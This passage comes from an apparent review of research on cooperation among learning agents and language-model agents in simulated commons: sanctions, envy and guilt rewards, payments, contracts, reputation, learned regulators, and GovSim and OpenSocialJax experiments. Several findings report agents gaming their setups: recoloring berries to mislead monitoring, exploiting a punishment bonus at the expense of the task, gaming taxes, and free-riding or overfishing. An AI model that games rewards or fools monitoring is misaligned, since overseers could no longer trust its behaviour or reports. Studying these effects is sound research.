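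Groups with the additional, pointless rule earned the most in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations in each of the two conditions with rules. The advantage was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, but only in the fourth and fifth after correction for the ten comparisons.

The researchers attribute the advantage of adding a pointless rule to the order in which the agents learned. Agents first stopped hitting unmarked targets, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only after that ate fewer forbidden berries. Forbidding a second berry gave them more offenders to practice on. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offense, so this practice also helped agents enforce the rule against the poisonous berry. With stronger enforcement, agents learned to avoid the poison more quickly.

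The evidence for this explanation is fairly good. The researchers put individual agents from different stages of training in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with the additional rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more likely to avoid a poisonous berry. Populations that punished more early in training also spent less time poisoned later, but this correlation was clear only with one rule (r = −0.79), not with two (r = −0.39, p = 0.15).

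The benefit depends on enforcement being hard to learn. A group that already knew how to punish would gain little from practicing it and would still be burdened by the pointless rule. The result also depends on the 15-point reward for hitting a marked agent, which is worth almost four berries. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the rules and a "hefty reward" for punishing, and have not shown that punishment would evolve.

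### Sanctions that pay for unpaid work

A group can get a river cleaned by punishing idlers or by rewarding cleaners. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that allowed both. Individuals on a grid choose a role at every step and learn from experience which one earns the most. In a settlement game, hunters and foragers bring in food, while cleaners limit the buildup of waste and soldiers prevent theft. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing from their roles. In a pasture game, herders graze either considerately or greedily, and workers, who also earn nothing, can help the grass grow back.

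A norm in this model is a table that sets how much each role gives to or takes from every other role. One norm that worked in a settlement with waste had only two rules. Hunters took 1.45 from each neighboring forager and gave 0.60 to each neighboring cleaner. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters could therefore collect 4.8 per step for work that otherwise earns nothing. These sanctions move food between individuals without destroying any, unlike the fines in the harvesting experiments with people.

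With such norms, self-interested learners came close to the best division of labor the researchers could find. Without norms, everyone in the settlement foraged, and everyone in the pasture grazed greedily until the grass was gone. In some settings workers could not help the grass, but the norms still led some individuals to become workers, because workers didn't graze. This reduced the number of grazers, as shooting had reduced the number of harvesters in Harvest.

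The individuals, however, did not choose whether to sanction, because the simulation applied the table automatically. A search procedure made random changes to the table and kept those that raised the group's average payoff, after subtracting a small penalty for each rule. The norms served the group because the researchers designed the search to select for that. Even so, the search often failed in the pasture. Only 4 of 30 runs in one of the five settings, and 7 of 30 in another, found a norm that led to sustainable grazing.

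### Learning rules without punishment

A penalty shows that a rule exists and also gives agents a reason to obey it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, studied the learning of rules alone by leaving out penalties. Their agents start with a list of 68 possible rules about apples, territories, cleaning and payment. Each agent assumes that the others share the same rules and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

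P(rule | actions) ∝ P(actions | rule) × P(rule)

For example, if a neighbor keeps passing up apples in someone else's territory, the agent becomes more confident that a rule forbids taking them.

A newcomer learned most of five rules from three experienced agents within 300 steps, while agents in the beam experiments needed many millions. But unlike those agents, the newcomer could see everything, had a working model of the world, and only had to choose from a list of possible rules. At the end, about two thirds of the rules it was confident about didn't exist. For example, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting very dirty, newcomers inferred a rule against moving when more than 55 percent of it was dirty.

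The researchers then gave agents limited lifespans and replaced those that died with newcomers. A ban on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations, such as the cleaners' duty to clean a dirty river, did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps. Newcomers had fewer chances to see anyone carry them out, because each obligation applied to only one role. This suggests that a norm of contributing to a public good may be harder for a group to maintain than a ban on overpicking.

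Groups that started with no shared rules also came to share some, many of them useless. No one enforced the rules, but the agents had a built-in penalty for breaking any rule they believed in. Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions would matter more where designers can't control agents' goals.

*NormGym* (2026) also tests how well a newcomer can infer a hidden norm, but here the newcomer infers it from public sanctions. The simulation penalizes every violation and nothing else, so a penalty always means that the agent broke the norm. The newcomer never has to work out whether another agent punished it by mistake or to get its food.

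### When agents have only a way to punish

Simply giving agents a way to punish often doesn't help. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, added a punishment action to several standard learning methods. In the Coin Game, one of their tests, two agents each have a color. An agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. Ordinary independent learners did not learn to punish effectively and kept taking each other's coins.

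In Tang and colleagues' method, each agent uses a learned detector to judge which of another agent's possible actions would hurt it most. The agent fines harmful actions in proportion to the detector's estimate of the harm, and fines less often if earlier fines have not reduced the offenses. This method did better than the alternatives in four worlds. Without the detector, the total reward in the Coin Game fell from about 24.6 to almost nothing.

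The study also gives a proof for a five-player public goods game that shows what the method assumes. Each player can contribute 1 to a fund that is tripled and divided equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of their own contribution and loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor an amount δ, a player does better by contributing when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

The payoff that players lose by imposing the fine doesn't appear in this condition, because they lose it whether or not they contribute. A formula, rather than the agent's policy, determines when it punishes. In simulations, groups cooperated fully with a fine of 0.3 even when imposing it reduced the punisher's payoff by 1.4. With a loss that large, an agent that could choose whether to punish would do better to leave it to others.

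Tang and colleagues also tried the Classifier Norm Model in the Coin Game. Both agents ended up punishing every action, which earned them bonuses, and never learned to collect coins. This shows that agents rewarded for punishing may pursue that reward at the expense of everything else. However, in a group of two, each agent has only one other from which to learn what the group disapproves of, and the Coin Game differs a lot from the worlds that Vinitsky and colleagues used, so the failure does not overturn their results.

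Agents that can discuss rules may not choose to punish each other either. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of language-model agents deliberated in 30 runs and never proposed that one agent should punish another at a loss to itself. They instead proposed penalties for the simulation or an overseer to apply. Peer punishment appeared only in rules produced by an evolutionary search.

### How much of the institution the agents built

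Agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' environments can monitor one another without effort. An agent's color shows whether it has been working, and the public record includes punishments that no one nearby saw. Users of a real commons have to patrol a forest or watch a canal gate to get the same information.

Agents still found a way to mislead the monitoring. In Allelopathic Harvest, eating could turn an agent gray even when the orchard was nearly all one color and needed little planting. Agents learned to keep recoloring berries so that others wouldn't mistake them for free-riders. The researchers solved the problem by adding a rule that made agents less likely to turn gray as one color took over.

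The freeze-then-fine beam also has a kind of graduated sanction built in, because a second hit brings a heavier penalty than the first. But the penalty depends on the number of hits rather than offenses, so an agent zapped again while frozen apparently receives the full fine even though it has had no chance to misbehave again. Maine's lobster gangs, by contrast, usually kept the heavier penalty for intruders who ignored a warning.

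The bonus for punishing has the largest effect on what the experiments can show. It removes second-order free-riding by assumption, because each agent is now rewarded for the act of punishing. Other researchers build in envy as the motive, and Yaman and colleagues make sanctioning automatic. An experiment that assumes a motive to punish can't explain where that motive comes from, though the assumption is reasonable in a model of people, since laboratory volunteers often pay to punish when selfish players would not.

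*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes another solution, a metanorm, under which agents punish both rule-breakers and agents that fail to punish rule-breakers. Köster and colleagues expect their agents would learn to do this too if the simulation marked agents that failed to punish a rule-breaker. The simulation would then also supply the reward for punishing those agents.

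Within these limits, the norm-learning agents learned for themselves to recognize violations from images, zap offenders, and change their own behavior to avoid punishment. No one told them to zap free-riders or which color to plant, and separate runs settled on different colors. Ordinary learners had the same beam and color marks, and in Allelopathic Harvest they fired about as often, but they coordinated less well. The norm-learning agents' advantage therefore came from the classifier and its bonuses, which made their punishment consistent.

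A useful next test would be to remove the designers' bonus after a norm has formed and let the agents keep learning. If they kept punishing free-riders, the norm would be self-sustaining. If each agent left the punishing to the others and free-riding returned, the norm would have depended on the bonus.

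## Fairness motives, payments, contracts, reputation and regulators

Learning agents can also cooperate without a bonus for punishing each other. Researchers have encouraged this by penalizing agents when rewards are unequal, letting them pay one another or choose partners, and putting a central planner in charge of the resource. Several of these methods change what the agents are rewarded for, so the cooperation may be as much a product of design as the conflict in Gathering.

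### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model of fairness from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that some people dislike earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. In a group of N players, a player who earns rᵢ has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other players. The term with α is a simple model of envy, and the term with β is a simple model of guilt. The agents did best with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

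Suppose one of five agents has stripped a patch and earned 10, while the others have earned 4 each. Any of the others can fine the greedy agent, which lowers the fining agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The table shows how an envious agent without guilt fares.

| | Own reward | Subtracted for envy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fines the greedy agent | 4 | 7.5 | −3.5 |
| The envious agent fines it | 3 | 3.75 | −0.75 |
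| Another agent fines it | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A selfish agent would lose a point by firing, but the envious agent gains 2.75. Envy therefore gives the agent a reason to punish, but it is still tempted to leave punishing to others because it would gain even more if another agent fired.

Guilt has a smaller effect in this example, reducing the greedy agent's 10 only to 9.7, but it can add up over many steps. Agents in these games earn apples at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, and subtracted the penalties at every step. If the totals fade by 5 percent per step, an agent that was level with the others and eats one extra apple loses 0.05 at first and 1 in total, which cancels the reward from the apple.

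To check that both worlds were dilemmas for ordinary agents, the researchers forced some agents to cooperate or defect by restricting what they could do. This is more reliable than inferring cooperation from an agent's training conditions, as the Gathering experiments did, although in Clean Up the agents that could still clean also needed a small group reward to encourage them.

Guilt helped most in Clean Up, where two of the five agents consistently did the cleaning. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a lot, even when only one agent in five was envious. That agent fined the others for overpicking, and the apples lasted.

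Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires. A guilty agent in Clean Up can quickly discover that cleaning produces apples for the others, which reduces its guilt. In Harvest it has to learn to hold back, and its guilt depends on a constantly changing arrangement of apples. A fine is a clearer signal because it arrives just when an agent overpicks.

Both solutions have drawbacks. The envious agents' fines destroyed much of what the group had gained, as fines also did in some experiments with people. Guilt works only if most of the group feels it, because selfish agents can exploit the guilty ones. Agents also need to see everyone's running total, which real users of a commons rarely can.

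When the researchers delayed the subtractions for guilt or envy, the benefits disappeared, so the timing mattered as well as the change in incentives. Overpicking normally does its damage much later. With a prompt penalty, the agent doesn't have to connect that damage to its overpicking, so part of the improvement comes from making the problem easier to learn.

In another test, with two agents in separate rooms, guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own apples. Envious agents pressed a button that removed apples from a richer partner, although they gained nothing by it. Envy, which protected the orchard in Harvest, can therefore also lead agents to destroy apples when no one has done anything wrong.

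### Altruism, belief and influence

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a concern for fairness with a direct interest in the other agent's reward. With two agents, the utility is

U = [w × r₁^ρ + (1 − w) × r₂^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where w is the weight an agent gives its own reward. When ρ is below 1, an uneven split is worth less. For example, with w and ρ both at 0.5, rewards of 9 and 1 are worth 4, while rewards of 5 and 5 are worth 5. The researchers applied the formula to future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents compared past ones.

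They tested pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam failed half the time.

| Agents | Runs in which both cleaned regularly | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Envy and guilt | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Combined reward, shared equally | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

The pairs that shared their reward equally had no conflict of interest, yet they earned far less than the altruistic and fair pairs. So much of the gain probably came from learning to divide the work better. The altruistic and fair agents were also unusually generous, because Wei and colleagues set w at 0.3, which gives the partner's reward more than twice the weight of the agent's own.

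Even generous players may not cooperate if they doubt each other. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyzes a single Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player adds a fraction a of the other's payoff to their own. Suppose R = 4, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, and a is 0.5 for both players. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 4 + 2 = 6 and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 2 + 1 = 3. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's choice, so altruism turns this Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

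In this example, a player should cooperate if the other player has at least a one in three chance of cooperating. Hashidate shows that when fear outweighs greed, groups with the same payoffs and accurate beliefs about how altruistic people are can settle on either cooperation or defection. Cooperation can also break down if players have too little confidence in their beliefs. The analysis has no learning agents, but it suggests that adding altruism to an agent's reward can leave a coordination problem unsolved, as happened in the stag hunts on the grid.

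In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for affecting what others do, without taking the others' rewards into account. After each action, the method estimates how another agent would have behaved if the first agent had acted differently. The reward increases with the size of the difference.

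This raised the group's total in both Clean Up and Harvest. In one Clean Up run, the influential agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when apples had grown. However, Jaques and colleagues warn that agents may also influence each other in uncooperative ways. For example, an agent can use its beam to scare others away from an orchard.

### Paying others to cooperate

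In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents pay each other. In the two-player version of their illustrative game, Escape Room, one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1. Any payment between 1 and 10 from the first agent to the second leaves both better off, yet ordinary independent learners never solved the game.

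Simply adding an action for giving rewards did not reliably help. Giving a reward works by changing what the recipient learns, so the giver benefits only in later episodes, but ordinary training credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. Yang and colleagues therefore used four steps to train a separate reward-giving rule for each agent.

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other under their current rules.
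2. Each agent updates its policy using all the reward it received, including payments.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment rule to increase its own reward in the new episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

Agents trained this way came close to the best possible result in Escape Room. In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one agent learned to clean while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected almost as many apples as a single controller trained to maximize their combined reward.

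Payment is simple with two agents, because the one who pays for cleaning gets the whole benefit. Suppose instead that an agent gives up 3 apples by cleaning and each of four others gains 2. The four gain 8 apples in total, so together they could pay the cleaner 3 and still benefit. But none would pay 3 alone to gain 2, and each would prefer the others to pay, so payment becomes another public good. Escape Room does not test this problem in the same way, and the Clean Up experiments had only one payer and one cleaner.

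Payment rules can also get worse. Late in training, the payer's rule in Clean Up began to reward its partner for firing the cleaning beam and missing, probably because the partner rarely missed by then. The norm-learning agents' classifier may have gotten worse for a similar reason.

The method requires a lot of information. Payers see what the other agents do, and in the basic version they also have direct access to the others' policies and how they learn. Another version estimates the policies from behavior, but still needs to know what the others see and earn. It also solved Escape Room, though more slowly. The payments are somewhat artificial, because they count as a cost when the payment rule is trained but are not deducted from the apples the payer has collected.

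Payments do not necessarily lead to mutual cooperation. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the payer defected and paid its partner to keep cooperating. Two paying agents, by contrast, learned to cooperate with each other.

Lupu and Precup's *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested the simpler approach of giving agents an action for sending each other rewards. According to Yang and colleagues, this can improve cooperation during some phases of training. Gifts need no enforcement because the giver sends them immediately, but the recipient doesn't have to do anything in return.

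### Contracts and the farmer who won't sign

A binding contract commits agents in advance to payments that depend on what they do. In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell reported that formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas among learning agents. The irrigation example shows why. Under a contract, any of the five farmers who stays home instead of clearing the ditch could have to pay 0.5 to each of the other four. A farmer who stays home would then gain 1 but pay 2, so everyone should work.

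Whether the farmers would sign depends on the terms. If the contract takes effect only when all five sign, a farmer who refuses gets 0 because nobody works, while one who signs gets 7. But a contract that binds only those who sign can stop them from shirking and still leave farmers a reason not to sign, because once four have signed, the fifth can stay home and get 8 while they do the work.

Someone also has to find out who worked and collect the payments. A simulation can do both automatically, but farmers would need monitors and probably a court. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people cooperated more when they could enter contracts that enforced a minimum contribution. In those experiments, as in a simulation, the researchers could see every contribution.

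### Reputation

Reputation can make an agent's current behavior affect its later encounters with different agents. In *Gossip Agents*, each agent forms opinions of the others from what it sees and can average them with the opinions of agents nearby. The researchers varied how far opinions spread, from not at all to the whole population.

They also wrote the rules by which agents judge one another. In Harvest, an agent loses standing by taking one of the last two apples in an observer's view and gains standing by leaving such an apple alone. When an observer sees no apples, it lowers the standing of every agent in view. An agent also loses standing by firing at an agent in good standing, but not by firing at one in bad standing.

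Agents that had kept overpicking harvested more than 110 apples each once they had reputations, up from about 50. They also removed each other from the game less often. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents regrouped at random, cooperation rose from almost none to about 95 percent.

Spreading opinions through the whole population gave the largest and most sustainable harvests, but also the least equal. Agents with bad reputations may have become targets for everyone and had little chance to recover. When agents shared opinions only with neighbors, they kept most of the benefit without the loss of equality. This is a reason to be careful with public records of offenders, even accurate ones.

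The improvement is weaker evidence for the effect of gossip than its size suggests, because each agent's reputation is added directly to its reward. Reputation ranges from −1 to 1, so the best reputation earns an agent 2 points more per round than the worst, while defecting in this Prisoner's Dilemma gains only 1 point. An agent could therefore learn to cooperate just to raise its reputation, even if no other agent treated it differently. Reputation is also an average of the whole population's opinions, even when agents cannot share them, so the simulation keeps a central record in every version with reputations.

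The agents always report their opinions truthfully, but a person competing for a resource could gain by spreading a false rumor that a rival was overharvesting, particularly if the rumor made it acceptable to attack the rival.

### Choosing a partner

Reputation can also work without being part of the reward. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), agents chose whom to play in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent saw only what every other agent had done in its latest game. Choosing a partner or being chosen earned no reward beyond the payoffs of the games that followed.

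Cooperation developed in stages. Agents first learned to defect, because they had not yet learned how to choose partners. From about 2,500 episodes, they increasingly picked partners that had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them. Cooperators therefore played more games, including some with each other. After about 5,000 episodes, agents began retaliating against exploiters, and by about 15,000 they mostly cooperated, using a strategy close to tit-for-tat. When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

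Being chosen matters because losing a cooperative partner can outweigh the gain from defecting. Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If that puts off a partner who would have cooperated in another game, the defector loses 3. The selfish incentive within each game is unchanged, but defecting can now reduce what an agent earns from other games.

The result depended on how much the agents experimented. Agents that made more random moves went through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end, while those that made too few didn't reach the cooperative stage. No payoff in the game was below zero, so an agent could be exploited but never ended up worse off than if nobody had chosen it.

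Partner choice is harder to apply in Harvest, where agents pick from a shared orchard. An agent cannot take its apples elsewhere and share them only with careful pickers, so it can choose its neighbors only by keeping the others out, as agents did with the beam.

### Regulators that write the rewards

A central regulator can change incentives for a whole group. In 2018, Baumann and colleagues had a planner give players extra rewards in two-player matrix games. In The AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, a planner learns a tax schedule while simulated workers learn how to earn. Caftory and colleagues note that the workers also learned to game the taxes.

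Caftory and colleagues' own regulator goes further by replacing the reward for eating apples. It ranks whole episodes of Harvest by a measure such as the group's total harvest, and then trains a neural network to predict how much each action contributed. If the predicted rewards in episodes x and y add up to sₓ and sᵧ, the network gives the probability that x is the better episode as

P(x better than y) = exp(sₓ) / [exp(sₓ) + exp(sᵧ)].

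Training adjusts the predictions to match the rankings, and the agents then learn from the predicted rewards.

With the learned reward, PPO agents escaped the collapse, which they had never done with the ordinary reward. One version of the regulator also learned to give less reward for eating an apple with no other apples around it, a rule nobody had programmed. When the researchers ranked episodes by equality as well as harvest, the agents' rewards became more equal.

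The agents avoided the collapse because the regulator no longer rewarded them for causing it. Caftory and colleagues contrast their method with explicit enforcement and punishment, but it gives the regulator more power over the agents than a fine would, because the regulator sets how much an apple is worth to them. A fined agent can still decide that the apple is worth the penalty.

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) kept part of the selfish reward. They ranked 500 episodes of random play by how well the group withstood a sudden loss of apples, inferred a reward from the ranking, and added it to each agent's reward for eating. With this combined reward, two agents in a small orchard ate the last apple in only 13.2 percent of episodes.

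In a larger orchard with four agents, agents with the combined reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents rewarded only for eating. They also ate more apples, about 23 on average compared with 17, so they did not preserve the orchard just by eating less.

Other versions did something close to that. Some of the inferred rewards scored well on resilience because they made agents leave apples uneaten, so Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also considered consumption when choosing among 27 versions. The one they chose relied on hand-picked features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest apple, and needed a view of the whole orchard. The regulator therefore had much less to learn than the term "learned incentives" suggests.

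### A planner tested with people

Koster and colleagues tested a regulator on human participants, whose motives it could not change. Four players shared a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, the regulator gave out some or all of the pool, and each player decided how much to return and kept the rest as earnings. Returned units grew by 40 percent.

If the planner gives out all 200 units, the players have to return about 143 in total to refill the pool, which leaves each player about 14 to keep. But although each returned unit adds 1.4 to the pool, the player who returned it gets back just 0.35 if the planner shares the pool equally. Each player is therefore tempted to keep everything.

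Koster and colleagues collected data from several hundred games played by people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained a planner on these simulated players to maximize total earnings and tested it with new groups of people.

| How the planner divided the pool | What happened over 40 rounds |
|---|---|
| Equally | Most pools collapsed, and 5% of games ended with all four players still active |
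| In proportion to each player's last return | 60% of games lasted, but none with all four players |
| Half equally, half in proportion | 30% of games ended with all four players |
| By the learned policy | 65% of games lasted, just over half of them with all four players |

Groups under the learned policy earned about 150 percent more than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the other rules, and divided the earnings more equally. The proportional rule fails because a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, so has nothing to return and gets nothing in every later round. The learned policy usually cut defectors off for one to five rounds and then gave them a generous share. It was also stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full.

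The temporary exclusions resemble the mild penalties in many long-lasting commons, because offenders get another chance to cooperate. The planner learned them from simulated players rather than from a rule about fairness. Because those players imitated people, the policy also worked on people. That result is better evidence than success with agents whose rewards the designers had written.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that approximated the policy. It divides a share w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned, with w = (pool/200)²². At 180 units, w is about 0.1, at 190 about 0.32, and at 200 it is 1. The planner therefore favors contributors until the pool is nearly full, and only then gives much to players who returned little.

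This rule earned people about as much as the original learned planner and divided the earnings more equally. A retrained planner later earned them somewhat more, but players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played with it again. The voting experiments described earlier suggest that people's view of an institution affects how they behave under it, so a small loss of efficiency may be worth accepting for a rule people can understand.

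Over three consecutive games, groups' earnings rose under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. But all the games were short, and the players could not talk, complain to the planner or replace it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which each participant is also a local pool and belongs to a network of overlapping exchanges.

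### Designed cooperation and the option to refuse

If a guilt weight of 0.05 is enough to make agents clean a river, cooperation in these worlds is as much a product of design as conflict is. For both, it is more useful to ask whether the behavior survives small changes to the setup and whether its cause has a counterpart outside the simulation. Loukides thought the fighting in Gathering taught us nothing because the designers had supplied the lasers, but by that standard we would also learn nothing from cooperation among agents with built-in guilt.

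The changes also vary widely in size. Partner choice leaves each game's payoffs unchanged, a reputation score can outweigh the whole gain from defecting, and Caftory and colleagues replace the original reward entirely. The larger the change, the less the result shows about whether agents can overcome the original dilemma.

One way to compare the mechanisms is to ask what would happen if a selfish agent could refuse to take part. The experiments mostly don't allow refusal. For example, Yang and colleagues' agents cannot reject a payment, and a chosen partner in Anastassacos and colleagues' game has to play. The answers below are therefore inferred from how each mechanism works.

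| Mechanism | What a selfish agent could refuse | Would cooperation survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | To feel guilty | Not if many refuse, because they can exploit the rest |
| Envy with fines | To be envious, but not to be fined | Yes, as long as someone still fines overpickers |
| Payments | To pay | Probably with one payer, less likely with many |
| Binding contract | To sign | Only if refusing costs more than signing |
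| Reputation added to reward | To care about its score | Only if others treat it worse |
| Partner choice | To play with defectors | Yes, because avoiding defectors is how it works |
| Learned reward | To accept the new reward | Probably not in a crowded orchard |
| Planner that allocates the pool | To return anything | Yes, if the planner controls all access |

Partner choice is the most robust of these mechanisms. Letting a chosen agent turn down a game would change little in the experiment, because an agent loses nothing even when it plays a defector. If exploitation did cause a loss, letting agents refuse would make it even harder for defectors to find partners.

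Fines and allocations still work for a less appealing reason, which is that unwilling agents have no choice. An agent that overpicks cannot opt out of being hit by a beam, and a player who returns nothing to Koster and colleagues' pool soon stops receiving anything. A planner cannot cut off access to a fishery in the same way. A crew that dislikes its allocation can fish at night anyway, so someone would have to pay people to watch the water.

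## Language-model agents governing a commons

Large language models are neural networks trained to continue text. Agents built on them can propose a fishing quota in words, argue about it and vote, which most of the trained agents in earlier sections could not do. Since 2024, researchers have put groups of language-model agents in charge of simulated fisheries, orchards and energy reserves to see whether they use these abilities to protect the shared resources.

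### Agents that have read about the commons

A language-model agent starts with what its model learned from human text, whereas an agent trained in Harvest starts with random moves and has to discover that apples are worth eating. That text probably includes Hardin's example of the shared pasture, Ostrom's studies of villages that managed common resources, and many stories about fair shares. Researchers describe the environment to the language-model agent in a written prompt, and it replies with an action.

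Researchers can retrain language models on social dilemmas, but in the experiments below the networks stay fixed, and "learning" means a change in the text that the agent sees. In *OpenSocialJax*, for example, agents play five trials on the same map. The simulation records facts that each agent has observed, such as the reward for a ripe red apple. The agent also keeps its own notes, and after each trial it rewrites them as a short list of lessons for the next. The lessons are stored only in that list.

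In reinforcement learning, reward directly changes the policy, whereas a language-model agent's reward is usually a sentence in the prompt, such as one stating that only the apples the agent eats count toward its score. The model might not act to maximize that score. When a group of these agents ruins a resource, the cause could therefore be selfish play, poor reasoning about the resource, or the wording of the task.

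### GovSim and the empty lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation that much of the later work builds on. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then find out what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

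The five agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. Each ton they take beyond that leaves two fewer tons the next month. If the agents would have split those two tons equally, the one that took the extra ton gains one ton now and loses 0.4 tons later. Even an agent that fully understands the lake can therefore have an incentive to overfish.

Each model played 15 runs of up to 12 months. GPT-4o agents did best, sustaining the resource to the end in 8 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Of the 13 models in the main comparison, 8 never sustained it to the end. Llama-3-70B's agents emptied the lake in the first month, catching an average of 20 tons each. With restraint, each could have caught 120 tons over the year.

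Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent, and most of what they said was negotiation. Talking also helps groups of people in laboratory experiments. The agents' agreements were fragile, however. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent. In one run, though, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

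Piatti and colleagues also found that groups lasted significantly longer with a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. But the prompt, as worded in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), states that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a given amount. This gives agents the sustainable catch, which they otherwise have to work out. Since Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects, that number may have helped more than the moral principle. Testing a prompt that gives the number without mentioning everyone else would help to separate the two effects.

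### Who cleans the river

*OpenSocialJax*, published in October 2026, tests much newer models in Clean Up and Harvest. In its version of Clean Up, agents have to discover which pairs of tools remove each kind of waste, and in what order to pick them up. In its version of Harvest, an apple's color and ripeness determine its value and how fast it grows back. The simulation draws these hidden rules from tens of millions of possibilities and keeps them fixed for five trials. Each of the eight models played in teams of five copies, with three sets of rules per world. The agents could not talk to each other.

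In Clean Up, agents running on almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first because they had learned how the tools worked. After that, fewer agents did the cleaning. The researchers measured this with the effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of each agent's squared share of the work. If one agent does 60 percent of the cleaning and the other four do 10 percent each, the number is 1 ÷ (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 2.5.

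A fall in the number of agents cleaning could just mean that agents are specializing, so the researchers also counted the total amount cleaned. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B cleaned nearly as much as before and earned as much or more, which fits a division of labor. GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna from OpenAI, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which fits free-riding. One GPT-6-Luna agent noted after the second trial that it had eaten 39 apples without going near the river, while a teammate in the same trial noted that it had cleared 49 cells of waste and eaten nothing.

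In Harvest, every team stripped the orchard before the end of the trial, even though the agents' prompt explains that a bare patch never grows back. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six models. It often waited for apples to regrow, and its orchards lasted longer than those of any other model. They lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because the others would strip the patches anyway. The other agents were copies of the same model, and many of them were writing down the same conclusion.

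The researchers then put five different models in one team. In Clean Up, the Claude agent noticed that one teammate never cleaned, but kept cleaning anyway. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. However, the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In Harvest, the Claude agent stopped limiting its own harvest, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others." It also recorded that zapping the worst offender once or twice had not changed that agent's behavior, which is understandable, since a zapped agent loses only 12 steps and the time it takes to walk back.

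The difference between Harvest and Clean Up matches their incentives. To draw Schelling diagrams, the researchers prompted GPT-6-Luna agents to care either about the group or only about themselves. In Harvest, selfish agents earned more than cooperative ones however many others cooperated. In Clean Up, a lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than an agent did when all five defected, because apples grow only if someone cleans. An agent in Clean Up therefore still has a selfish reason to clean when its teammates stop, but an agent in Harvest has no such reason to leave apples on the trees when others strip them.

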